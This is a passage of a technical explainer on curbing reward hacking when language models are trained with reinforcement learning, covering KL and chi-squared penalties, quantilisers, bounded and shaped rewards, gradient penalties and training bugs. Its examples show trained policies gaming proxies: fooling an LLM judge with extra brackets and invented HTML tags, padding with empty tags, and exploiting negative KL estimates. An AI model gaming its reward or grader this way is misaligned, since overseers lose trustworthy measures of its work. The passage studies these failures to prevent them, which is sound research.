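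A commenter on the forum version of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested that a monitor could look for improbable summaries of outputs instead of improbable tokens. Strange outputs with low divergence would probably have strange summaries, while the summaries of desirable outputs would look more ordinary. The commenter noted that someone would have to test whether the probabilities separate in this way.

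### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy changes the reference policy. Their theoretical imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

ν_α(action) = min ν(action), over all models ν in the plausible set.

The number α controls how plausible a model must be to belong to the set, and the set includes more models when α is smaller. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

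Suppose two equally plausible models disagree about three actions.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Ordinary average | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |

A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of 3 nats from the ordinary average but infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator, because one plausible model gives C zero probability.

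If the set contains the true model of the person, μ, then ν_α is never larger than μ. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so KL(π‖ν_α) ≥ KL(π‖μ) for every policy π. Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and never does anything the person would never do. By choosing a small enough α, the designer can make the probability that the set contains the true model at every step as close to one as desired.

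The idea comes from earlier work on imitation, introduced in the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. That work also proved that requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time. But an imitator may still need a person's help indefinitely, and where plausible models disagree about everything, it can only ask for help. Cohen and colleagues also accept that avoiding radically inhuman behaviour would keep a system from reaching its full potential.

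Nobody has built this reference policy for a language model because nobody knows how to compute it. It requires weights for an enormous range of possible models of the person, whereas ordinary training produces a single network that approximates their average. A group of separately trained networks might substitute for it, and the minimum of their probabilities would be easy to calculate. But the guarantee holds only if the group includes a correct model of the person, and networks trained on the same data may all give some probability to the same bad action. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend such a group where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

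A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026), extends the case for asking for help to settings where some mistakes are permanent, so learning by trying everything is unacceptable. It proves that, under standard assumptions, an agent can learn both safely and effectively by asking a mentor for help and applying what it learns to similar situations. An engineer training a language model today still has to use an ordinary predictor as the reference and watch for simple, repetitive behaviour that a low KL figure would not reveal.

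## Other ways to limit how far the policy moves

A KL penalty on actions can stay small even when the policy reaches states that the reference rarely visits, because the policy can get there while staying close to the reference in every action. The penalty also grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio, and it discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Researchers have proposed separate remedies for these faults, and some do not limit distance from the reference at all.

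### Small changes in action, large changes in state

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, in which the policy chooses insulin doses. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. If the policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, the two action distributions look alike, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

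They therefore compare occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the share of time it spends in state s taking action a, with later steps weighted less. The policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) · R(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same average reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also use the reference's occupancy measure to define reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference does. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary driving, but a policy trained on it learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the main road fast and left other cars waiting indefinitely. Under this definition,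 a reasonable proxy can be completely wrong in states and actions the reference rarely visits. The definition is also lenient, since a policy that exploits the proxy but still earns more true reward than the reference does not count as hacking.

Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference and T its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Their main theorem is

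T ≥ (1/r) · [G − √((1 − r²) · χ²)],

where χ² is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits.

The proof splits the proxy, in standardised units, into r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1. Moving from the reference to the new policy can change the mean of any quantity with variance 1 by at most √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

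This suggests maximising the proxy reward minus λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost none of the possible penalties on action distributions can give such a bound. Their bound applies only if the policy avoids states and actions that the reference never visits, and it does not guarantee that any policy will beat the reference.

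Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak and derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

T ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

Both bounds become positive when G² exceeds (1 − r²) · χ², so the newer one does not certify any additional policies as better than the reference, but it does rank policies differently. In five environments, policies trained on it did better under the worst such reward, which is what that training optimises.

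### How χ² divergence treats a rare output

χ² divergence depends on the probability ratio itself, where KL divergence uses only its logarithm. The exploit in the earlier three-output example had a reference probability of 0.0001. The table shows what happens when a policy multiplies that probability and scales down the other two outputs equally.

| Exploit's probability multiplied by | Share of outputs | KL (nats) | χ² | √χ² |
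|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.60 | 99.8 | 9.99 |

A policy can write the exploit 1,000 times as often as the reference does with a KL divergence of only 0.60 nats, but its χ² divergence is then almost 100. If the reward has finite variance under the reference, limiting χ² also limits the mean reward, whereas limiting KL does not when the reward is heavy-tailed.

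In this example, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.95 under the reference, σ is 0.31, and the theorem's λ is 0.10. The policy that maximises the χ² objective produces the excellent output 96% of the time and the exploit 4% of the time. Its true reward is 1.92, compared with about 1.15 for the best result under a KL penalty at any β.

λ depends on r, which an engineer would have to estimate by comparing the proxy with careful human judgements. A sample of 1,000 reference outputs has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. In such a sample the two rewards agree perfectly, so the estimated r is 1, which makes λ 0 and removes the penalty. If the exploit's mistaken reward were 1,000 instead of 10, the true correlation would be slightly negative and the theorem would not apply.

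### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a chatbot and a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot is meant to water tomatoes but also gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. Each number below is the median true reward of five runs, and higher is better.

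| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL between occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 16.81 | 6.86 |
| χ² between occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
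| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the disasters of unpenalised training in every environment, but with insulin and the pandemic it gave no real improvement on the reference policy. With insulin, nearly all of the further gain came from comparing occupancies instead of actions, as the glucose example suggests. With the tomatoes, most of the gain came from replacing KL with χ². The chatbot's episode ends after one reply, so the action and occupancy versions of the penalty are identical there. Its gain of 0.13 from χ² is smaller than the variation between the KL runs.

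These results use the best coefficient for each method, chosen by true reward, which an engineer would not normally have. The methods with χ² and occupancy also did well over a wider range of coefficients, which may be the more useful finding. Computing the divergence between occupancies exactly is impractical, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a learned classifier that can be wrong.

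### Capping the probability ratio

Instead of penalising large ratios, one can forbid them. Jessica Taylor proposed this in *Quantilizers* (2016), while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A q-quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q of the probability, and samples from that part. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, even one nobody has thought of, it follows that

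Σ π(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π_ref(a) · c(a).

MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a 0.1-quantiliser, whose expected cost is at most ten times that of the reference. No strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy reward. Best-of-n sampling meets the same condition with a factor of n, because an output must be among the n samples to be chosen.

In the three-output example, a 0.1-quantiliser produces the excellent output 99.9% of the time and the exploit 0.1%, with a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL penalty with a β of about 1.05 allows the same divergence, but the resulting policy produces the exploit 31% of the time. The quantiliser does better because its cap on the exploit's probability depends only on how rare the exploit is under the reference, so raising the mistaken reward from 10 to a million would not change the result. An engineer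 still has to choose q without knowing how rare the exploit is, and at q = 0.0001 the quantiliser would produce only the exploit.

The guarantee weakens quickly over a long task. If an agent makes 20 decisions, each with a cap of 10, the whole sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the direction of the proxy's errors also matters. Suppose the proxy can overrate an action by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If the reference does acceptably on average, its overrated actions cannot be both common and terrible, and quantilising gives the best guarantee available. If the proxy can also underrate actions without limit, the reference may do well on average only because of hidden benefits in the low-scoring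 actions that a quantiliser discards. Only plain imitation of the reference then has any guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers, with mixed results, on driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing video pinball, where players can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers were networks trained to imitate the top-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations. They beat ordinary reinforcement learning on true reward in all three tasks, but did substantially better than the baseline of imitating all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. In pinball, the one task where the theory gave a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than this baseline. The pinball data had only 380 games, so a small q left very little to learn from.

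Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is sceptical of this family of methods. It predicts that optimising less strongly would reduce performance too much, because the restriction applies equally to good and bad plans. It is more favourable to shortening the planning horizon, so that training never rewards an elaborate plan for its distant results.

### Bounding the reward

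The exploit in the example dominates because its mistaken reward is five times the best legitimate one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, prevent this by replacing the reward r with

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the reward model's score for a reference output to the same prompt. The result lies between 0 and 1. Under the usual model of preferences, it is the probability that the reward model assigns to the new output being preferred to the reference output. It rises fastest when the two are about equal and levels off once the new output is clearly ahead.

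If the ordinary output is the reference, the three rewards of 1, 2 and 10 become 0.50, 0.73 and 1.00. The exploit still has the highest reward, but its advantage over the excellent output shrinks from 8 to 0.27. As β falls, the excellent output now overtakes the ordinary one before the exploit does. At β = 0.06, the policy produces the excellent output 78% of the time and the exploit 7% of the time, which gives an average true reward of 1.71. Below about β = 0.04, the exploit dominates again.

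Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, with PPO and used a stronger model to compare its answers with those from before reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on the raw reward won 0.1% of comparisons on one benchmark, after adjustment for length, while the policy trained on the bounded reward won 71%. Capping the reward at 5 also helped, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

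The kind of bound matters. Clipping each reward to within one standard deviation of the running average gave a win rate of zero, probably because the running average rises with the policy's scores, which raises the upper limit too. The new reward also helped less with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think much of its benefit comes from steadying the critic, a network that predicts future reward, which PPO has and GRPO does not. A bounded reward also does not remove an exploit that is easy to reach. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the teacher still went silent even though its reward for each reply was between 0 and 1.

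### Why total variation is a poor limit

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. It is simple and always lies between 0 and 1, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it makes a poor limit. A policy that maximises reward under a total-variation limit raises the probability only of actions with the highest possible expected reward.

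This happens because moving a given amount of probability uses the same budget wherever the probability goes. Reward is therefore highest when the policy takes probability from low-reward actions and gives all of it to the highest-reward one. In the three-output example, a budget of 0.1 would raise the exploit from 0.01% to about 10% of outputs at the expense of the ordinary output, while the excellent output would become no more likely.

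This would happen even if the reference were a perfect copy of a trusted person. Total variation also lets the policy start doing things that the person would never do, since it treats raising an action's probability from 0% to 10% the same as raising it from 40% to 50%. KL divergence would be infinite in the first case. Cohen and colleagues therefore still prefer KL, despite their results on how a policy can exploit an imperfect imitator.

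### Looking for flat optima

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) drops the limit on how far the policy moves and instead tries to keep it where the reward model is accurate. The method subtracts a multiple of ‖∇J‖² from the objective, where J is the expected proxy reward and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This favours flat optima, where a small change in the parameters hardly changes the reward.

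The argument for a link with accuracy has three steps:

1. Penalising the size of the gradient leads training to flatter optima.
2. At a flat optimum, the policy rarely writes two similar outputs with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, any such pair means that the proxy is wrong about at least one of them. Fewer such pairs therefore mean fewer errors of this kind.

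The last step shows that sharp differences imply errors, but it doesn't show that a reward model is accurate where its reward is flat. The model could be wrong by the same amount over a wide region, and the paper acknowledges that its method might then even encourage exploitation. The proof also assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. The assumption that the true reward changes gradually is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

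The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. The table gives win rates on general instructions and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all in percent. For GSM8K, the reward came from either an exact check of the answer or a small language model acting as judge. Sizes refer to the trained policy, in billions of parameters.

| Training | Instructions, 3B | Exact check, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
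|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 52.1 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 44.2 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. The gradient grew as this began, so its size may be a useful warning sign. With the exact check, the KL penalty lowered accuracy while the gradient penalty raised it. The gradient penalty needs a second gradient calculation, which increased update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one setup. Generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds, so the added time was small by comparison.

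The same paper explains the success of reference resets in this way. After each reset the gradient jumped, and it fell substantially only once the reward had stopped rising. The reward model's errors on the policy's outputs fell with it. This suggests training for some time after the reward levels off before the next reset. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62% to 78%. Two of the other three models also improved by 8 to 16 points, and the fourth did not improve. On general instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed KL penalty for one model size and worse for the other two, so their advantage seems to depend on the task.

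### Whether a limit repairs the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object in general to limiting how far the policy moves. They argue that such limits can suppress valuable improvements and that the policy still optimises the same faulty reward. They propose changing the reward signal instead.

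The method minimises regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy one could have chosen knowing the true reward. It aims to keep regret small however an imagined adversary changes the rewards for each prompt, within a total of δ. In practice, this adds a bonus to outputs that score well but that the policy still produces too rarely. Minimising regret is less cautious than maximising the worst-case reward, because it still uses the proxy's ranking of the outputs.

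A test on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy used a separate reward model in place of the true reward. The best improvement during training was 1.43 with the new method, 1.27 with GRPO and 0.79 when maximising worst-case reward. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled output, reached 1.17. None of the nine methods was an ordinary KL penalty, so the test does not show that the new method beats one.

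The criticism is fair, since limiting how far the policy moves doesn't correct a wrong score, but the reference policy contains information that the reward lacks. In the three-output example, the exploit's reward is wrong by 10, so δ = 10 is just large enough to cover the error. The regret formula then gives the exploit 90% of outputs, because under its assumptions the exploit might really be worth 20, and never writing it would be a serious mistake. The formula doesn't use how rarely the reference policy writes the exploit, which is the best evidence that something is wrong. As δ grows, the ideal policy approaches an equal probability for every possible text, and nearly all of those texts would be nonsense.

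Wang and colleagues give a reason to limit divergence. They take the inequality that limits the mean of a light-tailed reward at a given KL divergence and apply it to the proxy's error, the absolute difference between the proxy and true rewards. If the difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 on the reference's outputs, a policy within 10 nats of the reference has an average error of at most about 4.6. The bound is loose and fails if the errors are heavy-tailed, but it doesn't require knowing which outputs the proxy scores wrongly. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to set δ, which they increase as the policy's KL divergence from its starting model grows.

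## When the policy can exploit the added term itself

Penalties, bonuses and reshaped rewards all change the quantity that training maximises, and each can contain errors of its own. If r is the original proxy reward, p the added term and λ its weight, training uses only the sum r + λp, so equal gains in r and λp have the same effect on the update. Training can therefore reinforce an output because an error raises p, just as it can when an error raises r.

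Suppose an engineer adds a term p to stop a known exploit. The term penalises that exploit as intended, but it also mistakenly gives a high value to another bad output.

| Output | True reward | r | p | r + λp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Old exploit | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 − 2λ |
| New exploit | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 + λ |

No value of λ gives the honest output the highest sum of the three, because it beats the old exploit only if λ is above 0.5 and the new one only if λ is below 0. The old exploit has the highest sum when λ is below one third, and the new exploit does when λ is above that. An engineer who looks only for the old exploit would see it disappear as λ rises and might conclude that the added term had worked.

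If p could never be positive, the new exploit would score at most 1, and the honest output would at least tie for first place at any λ above 0.5. A term that can only lower reward never raises a bad output above its score under r, but it can still do harm by penalising good outputs. If p were −1 for the honest output and 0 for a lazy one with r = 0.5, the lazy output would score highest at any λ above 0.5.

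A term is safer when it gives honest outputs the highest value available. The sign of p alone doesn't show whether a term is safe, because subtracting 1 from every value of p in the table would leave none of them positive without changing the ranking. The sign does matter when a term applies at every step, because a bonus per step favours long outputs and a penalty per step favours short ones.

Even a fixed penalty can raise an output's reward if it replaces the reward model's score. Ziegler and colleagues required a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens of each continuation, and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1 in place of its score. The policy could therefore gain 2 points by omitting the full stop from a continuation that would have scored −3. This probably mattered little, since most outputs scored above −1, but subtracting a penalty from the score would have avoided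 the problem.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that one family of added rewards can't create a new best policy. The paper studies reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a system towards a distant goal.

Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how shaping can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining 1 point per round trip by moving back and forth without reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm that describes the same failure in a more complicated bicycle task. They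 rewarded driving towards the goal without penalising driving away from it, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues' solution assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. The added reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal and γ is 1, a move forward adds 3 points and a move back subtracts 3. The round trip then costs 2 points, as it did before shaping.

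Adding up these rewards over an episode of T steps shows why this works in general. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends, so the discounted total is

γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the added reward totals −Φ(s_0). The policy does not choose the starting state s_0, so every policy's expected reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal. The condition on final states is needed when episodes can end in different ways, because a policy could otherwise earn reward by ending wherever the potential was highest.

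*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal, except multiplying it by a positive factor or adding a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends this by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

A KL penalty is not one of these safe additions. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the penalty on each token is β(log π − log π_ref). The log π_ref part is a difference of potentials, with Φ equal to the reference's log-probability for the text so far. But when the text ends, this potential is log π_ref(y), which varies between outputs, rather than zero. The log π part depends on the policy in training, so it is not a fixed function of the states. The penalty therefore changes the best policy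 from one that always writes the highest-scoring output to π*, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β).

The penalty is useful only if it changes which policy is best. In the earlier example with three outputs, the best policy under the proxy reward alone always writes the exploit, so an added term that preserved that policy would preserve the exploit. Potential-based shaping prevents an added term from changing the best policy, which helps when the original reward is sound but can't fix a faulty one.

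It is meant to speed up learning. In one of the original experiments, an agent crossing a grid lost 1 point per step and moved in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the reward the agent could still expect. If the potential exactly equalled the best achievable future reward, every state would have the same value after shaping, and learning would be easy.

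The benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the algorithm. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) proves that for algorithms that learn the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as starting from different initial estimates. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues) proves that shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make individual gradient estimates noisier. This limitation is relevant to language models because PPO and GRPO, which are used to train them, are policy-gradient methods. In robotics, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful projects have used simpler shaping rewards without the guarantee.

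Gupta and colleagues propose learning how much weight to give an added reward. An inner loop trains a policy on a combination of the original and added rewards, and an outer loop adjusts the combination to improve the policy's score on the original reward. If the added reward is misleading, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero. This works only if the original reward is trustworthy. In the table of three outputs, an outer loop that scored policies by r would choose a λ below one third and select the old exploit, which has r = 2. Scoring policies by true reward would give zero at every positive λ, which would at least show the engineer that p needs to change.

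### When the KL estimate becomes negative

The true KL divergence is never negative, but training subtracts an estimate of it, and a negative estimate raises the reward. Individual K1 estimates, log(π/π_ref), can be negative, but positive ones outweigh them on average when the tokens come from the policy itself. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, a guide to the TRL training library, warns that this can fail when the text-generation software changes how it samples.

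Let μ be the distribution that the tokens actually come from. The average of K1 is then

KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π).

With ordinary sampling, μ equals π, so the second term is zero and the average is the true divergence. When μ and π differ, the second term can be larger than the first. The penalised reward then improves as π moves away from μ, even if the software produces the same text.

A minimum output length can cause this. The software ignores the token that ends the text until the output is long enough. If the policy gives almost all its probability to ending, the software has to pick some other token, to which the policy gives very little. Suppose that token has a log-probability of −9 under the policy and −2 under the reference. Then

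K1 = −9 − (−2) = −7,

and with β = 0.1, subtracting β · K1 adds 0.7 to the reward. Two such tokens add 1.4, which is more than a verifier typically gives for a correct answer.

Copies of the guide differ on this case. The *Training FAQ* describes a policy that gives the ending token a very low probability and all other tokens high ones, which would make K1 positive for the tokens the software picks. *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a forum thread, quotes another version of the guide in which the policy gives the ending token a high probability and all other tokens very low ones, which produces a bonus.

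Top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens, can have the same effect. Suppose k is 2, and the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.45 each and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over 100 others. The policy lowers each of the two leading tokens to 0.05 and raises each of the others to 0.009. The software still picks each leading token half the time, so the text looks the same. But K1 is now ln(0.05/0.45), or −2.2, at every position. Over 100 such tokens, with β = 0.1, the policy gains 22 units of reward. Its true divergence from the reference is about 1.8 nats per token, so it should have received a penalty of 18.

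The version of the guide in the forum thread also covers padding. When software generates a batch of outputs, it fills the shorter ones with padding tokens until the longest is finished. If the code includes the padding in the KL calculation, the policy can gain reward by giving padding tokens very low probabilities. Suppose an output ends after 50 tokens, the longest in the batch has 200, and K1 is −1 at each of the 150 padded positions. The padding then adds 15 units of reward at β = 0.1. Shorter outputs have more padding, so this error also rewards stopping early.

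Training can find these bonuses indirectly. PPO credits each token with the rewards that come after it. If a phrase leads to a point where the policy would almost certainly stop, but the software forces it to continue, the negative KL estimates that follow make the phrase more likely. The update also does little to lower the probability of the forbidden token, because that token never appears in the samples. Hugging Face warns in its guide that exploiting such a bug can be much easier than learning the actual task, but gives no measurements of how often this happens.

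Replacing negative estimates with zero would inflate the average penalty. In the earlier example of a policy close to its reference, K1 was −0.182 for one token and 0.223 for the other, each with probability one half. Setting the negative value to zero raises the average to 0.11 nats, more than five times the true divergence of 0.020. K3 is never negative, but using it in the reward causes a different problem. For the token with log-probabilities of −9 and −2, K3 is about 1,089, so the bonus of 0.7 becomes a penalty of 109. The policy already gives this token too little probability, and the penalty would discourage it further.

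### Sampling settings and warning signs

It is safer to sample from the policy without alterations. Hugging Face's guide recommends these settings:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `min_length` | −1 | The policy can end the text at any point |
| `top_k` | 0 | Sampling is not limited to the k most probable tokens |
| `top_p` | 1.0 | Sampling does not exclude the least probable tokens |
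| `do_sample` | True | The software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities |
| `pad_token_id` | The ending token | Models without a padding token have something to use |

The guide's example also sets a maximum length of 32 new tokens. A maximum causes less trouble than a minimum because it stops the output without changing how the software chose the earlier tokens. When the ending token is also used as padding, the KL calculation should include the first ending token, which the policy chose, and exclude the copies after it.

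OpenAI's original code followed similar rules. According to Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), it sampled from the whole vocabulary and kept generating to a fixed length even after an ending token, so its responses needed no padding. Before calculating log-probabilities, it also divided the network's raw scores by the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. In an informal test without this step, the measured KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse. The penalty calculation should therefore use the same temperature as text generation.

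If outputs need a certain form, the engineer can put that requirement in the reward and leave the sampling unchanged. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's PPO implementation, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the score of any output that fails to end properly. A similar penalty could discourage outputs that are too short.

The *PPO Trainer* page lists K1 as the default estimator, with a β of 0.05. The software logs the total reward after the KL term, which the page says should keep going up if training works as intended. However, this total also goes up when the policy exploits a negative KL estimate. The software also logs the reward model's score and the KL estimate separately. If the total rises while the score stays flat and the KL estimate falls, this suggests that the gain comes from the penalty.

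The *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10. A slightly negative average near the start of a run may be noise, because the true divergence is then close to zero and individual K1 values vary widely. An average that stays negative or keeps falling is more serious.

*Unstable PPO training*, a forum post, describes an extreme case. A user trained a small language model to answer questions, with a reward from another model that judged whether a text answered the question. TRL printed a warning that the KL estimate had reached −5,529.82 and that training might be failing. At the current default β of 0.05, this would add 276 units of reward. In the log, the average ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities exceeded two quadrillion, when it should stay close to 1. The run then failed with invalid numbers.

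A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The user had also tried setting a minimum output length, which the guide lists as a cause of negative KL estimates. The KL penalty was no longer restraining the policy, but the post does not establish whether the policy was exploiting the estimate or the numbers had already become meaningless for another reason. The huge probability ratio makes the second explanation plausible.

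### Rewards and corrections for length

A length reward can create a new exploit even when it is coded correctly. Liao and colleagues' video model earned its format reward while leaving its observation tags empty, so they added a reward for length. Some outputs then earned the length reward by adding extra pairs of tags that contributed no meaningful reasoning.

The length reward counted tokens, and empty tags were an easy way to add them. Liao and colleagues conclude that the task needs better reward functions, but they don't report how often the new exploit occurred.

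They also trained a version with a simpler prompt that asked only for a short answer, so it needed no format reward. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 35.4 on a spatial reasoning benchmark when trained this way, compared with 31.2 when it had to write observations and 23.3 before training. The different prompts may account for the gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward. The result still suggests trying to remove a faulty term before adding another to correct it.

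A length penalty can also leave the original problem in place. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods that also need no separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the results with summaries from the dataset. As the divergence from the reference grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a weaker constraint peaked within the first quarter of the training data and then got worse.

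Earlier work had found that DPO exaggerates a preference for long outputs in the training data and proposed a length correction to the objective. Rafailov and colleagues tested this correction on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It changed the relationship between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation, and they say it may have made the problem worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the standard one, although its win rate was higher after adjusting for length.

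They also measured how well output length predicted the log-ratio between the policy and the reference, which serves as DPO's implicit reward. Length was a better predictor for smaller models and under smaller KL budgets. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. If so, strengthening the KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation could increase the model's reliance on length.

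This experiment shows that length was only one of the features the policy could exploit. It does not show that the policy exploited the correction itself, as Liao and colleagues' model exploited its length reward. Shorter outputs alone would not show that overoptimisation had stopped, so an engineer who adds a length correction should judge it by overall quality at several KL divergences.

### Reversed signs

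A coding error can turn a penalty into a bonus directly. The bug that led Ziegler and colleagues' model to write sexually explicit text involved the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the result depends on exactly how they changed. There are four possible objectives:

| Objective | What the best policy writes |
|---|---|
| r − β · KL | Natural text with high scores |
| −r − β · KL | Natural text with low scores |
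| r + β · KL | One very unlikely string, chosen partly for a high score |
| −r + β · KL | One very unlikely string, chosen partly for a low score |

With a plus sign before the KL term, the best policy always writes the single output with the highest value of

±r(y) + β · log[1/π_ref(y)],

so it gains reward by choosing text that the reference almost never produces. The model's vocabulary had 50,257 tokens and each continuation had 24. At least one string of that length must have a reference probability of 50,257⁻²⁴ or less, which is worth at least 260 nats. At β = 0.1, that adds 26 units of reward, while the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of only 1 on the reference's outputs. The KL term would dominate, and the text would be gibberish.

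If each term had changed sign once, the objective would have been −r + β · KL, which leads to gibberish. But Ziegler and colleagues describe natural text with the lowest possible ratings, which requires −r − β · KL. The bug probably reversed the combined reward, which already included the penalty, and also reversed the penalty inside it. The penalty would have changed sign twice and ended up correct.

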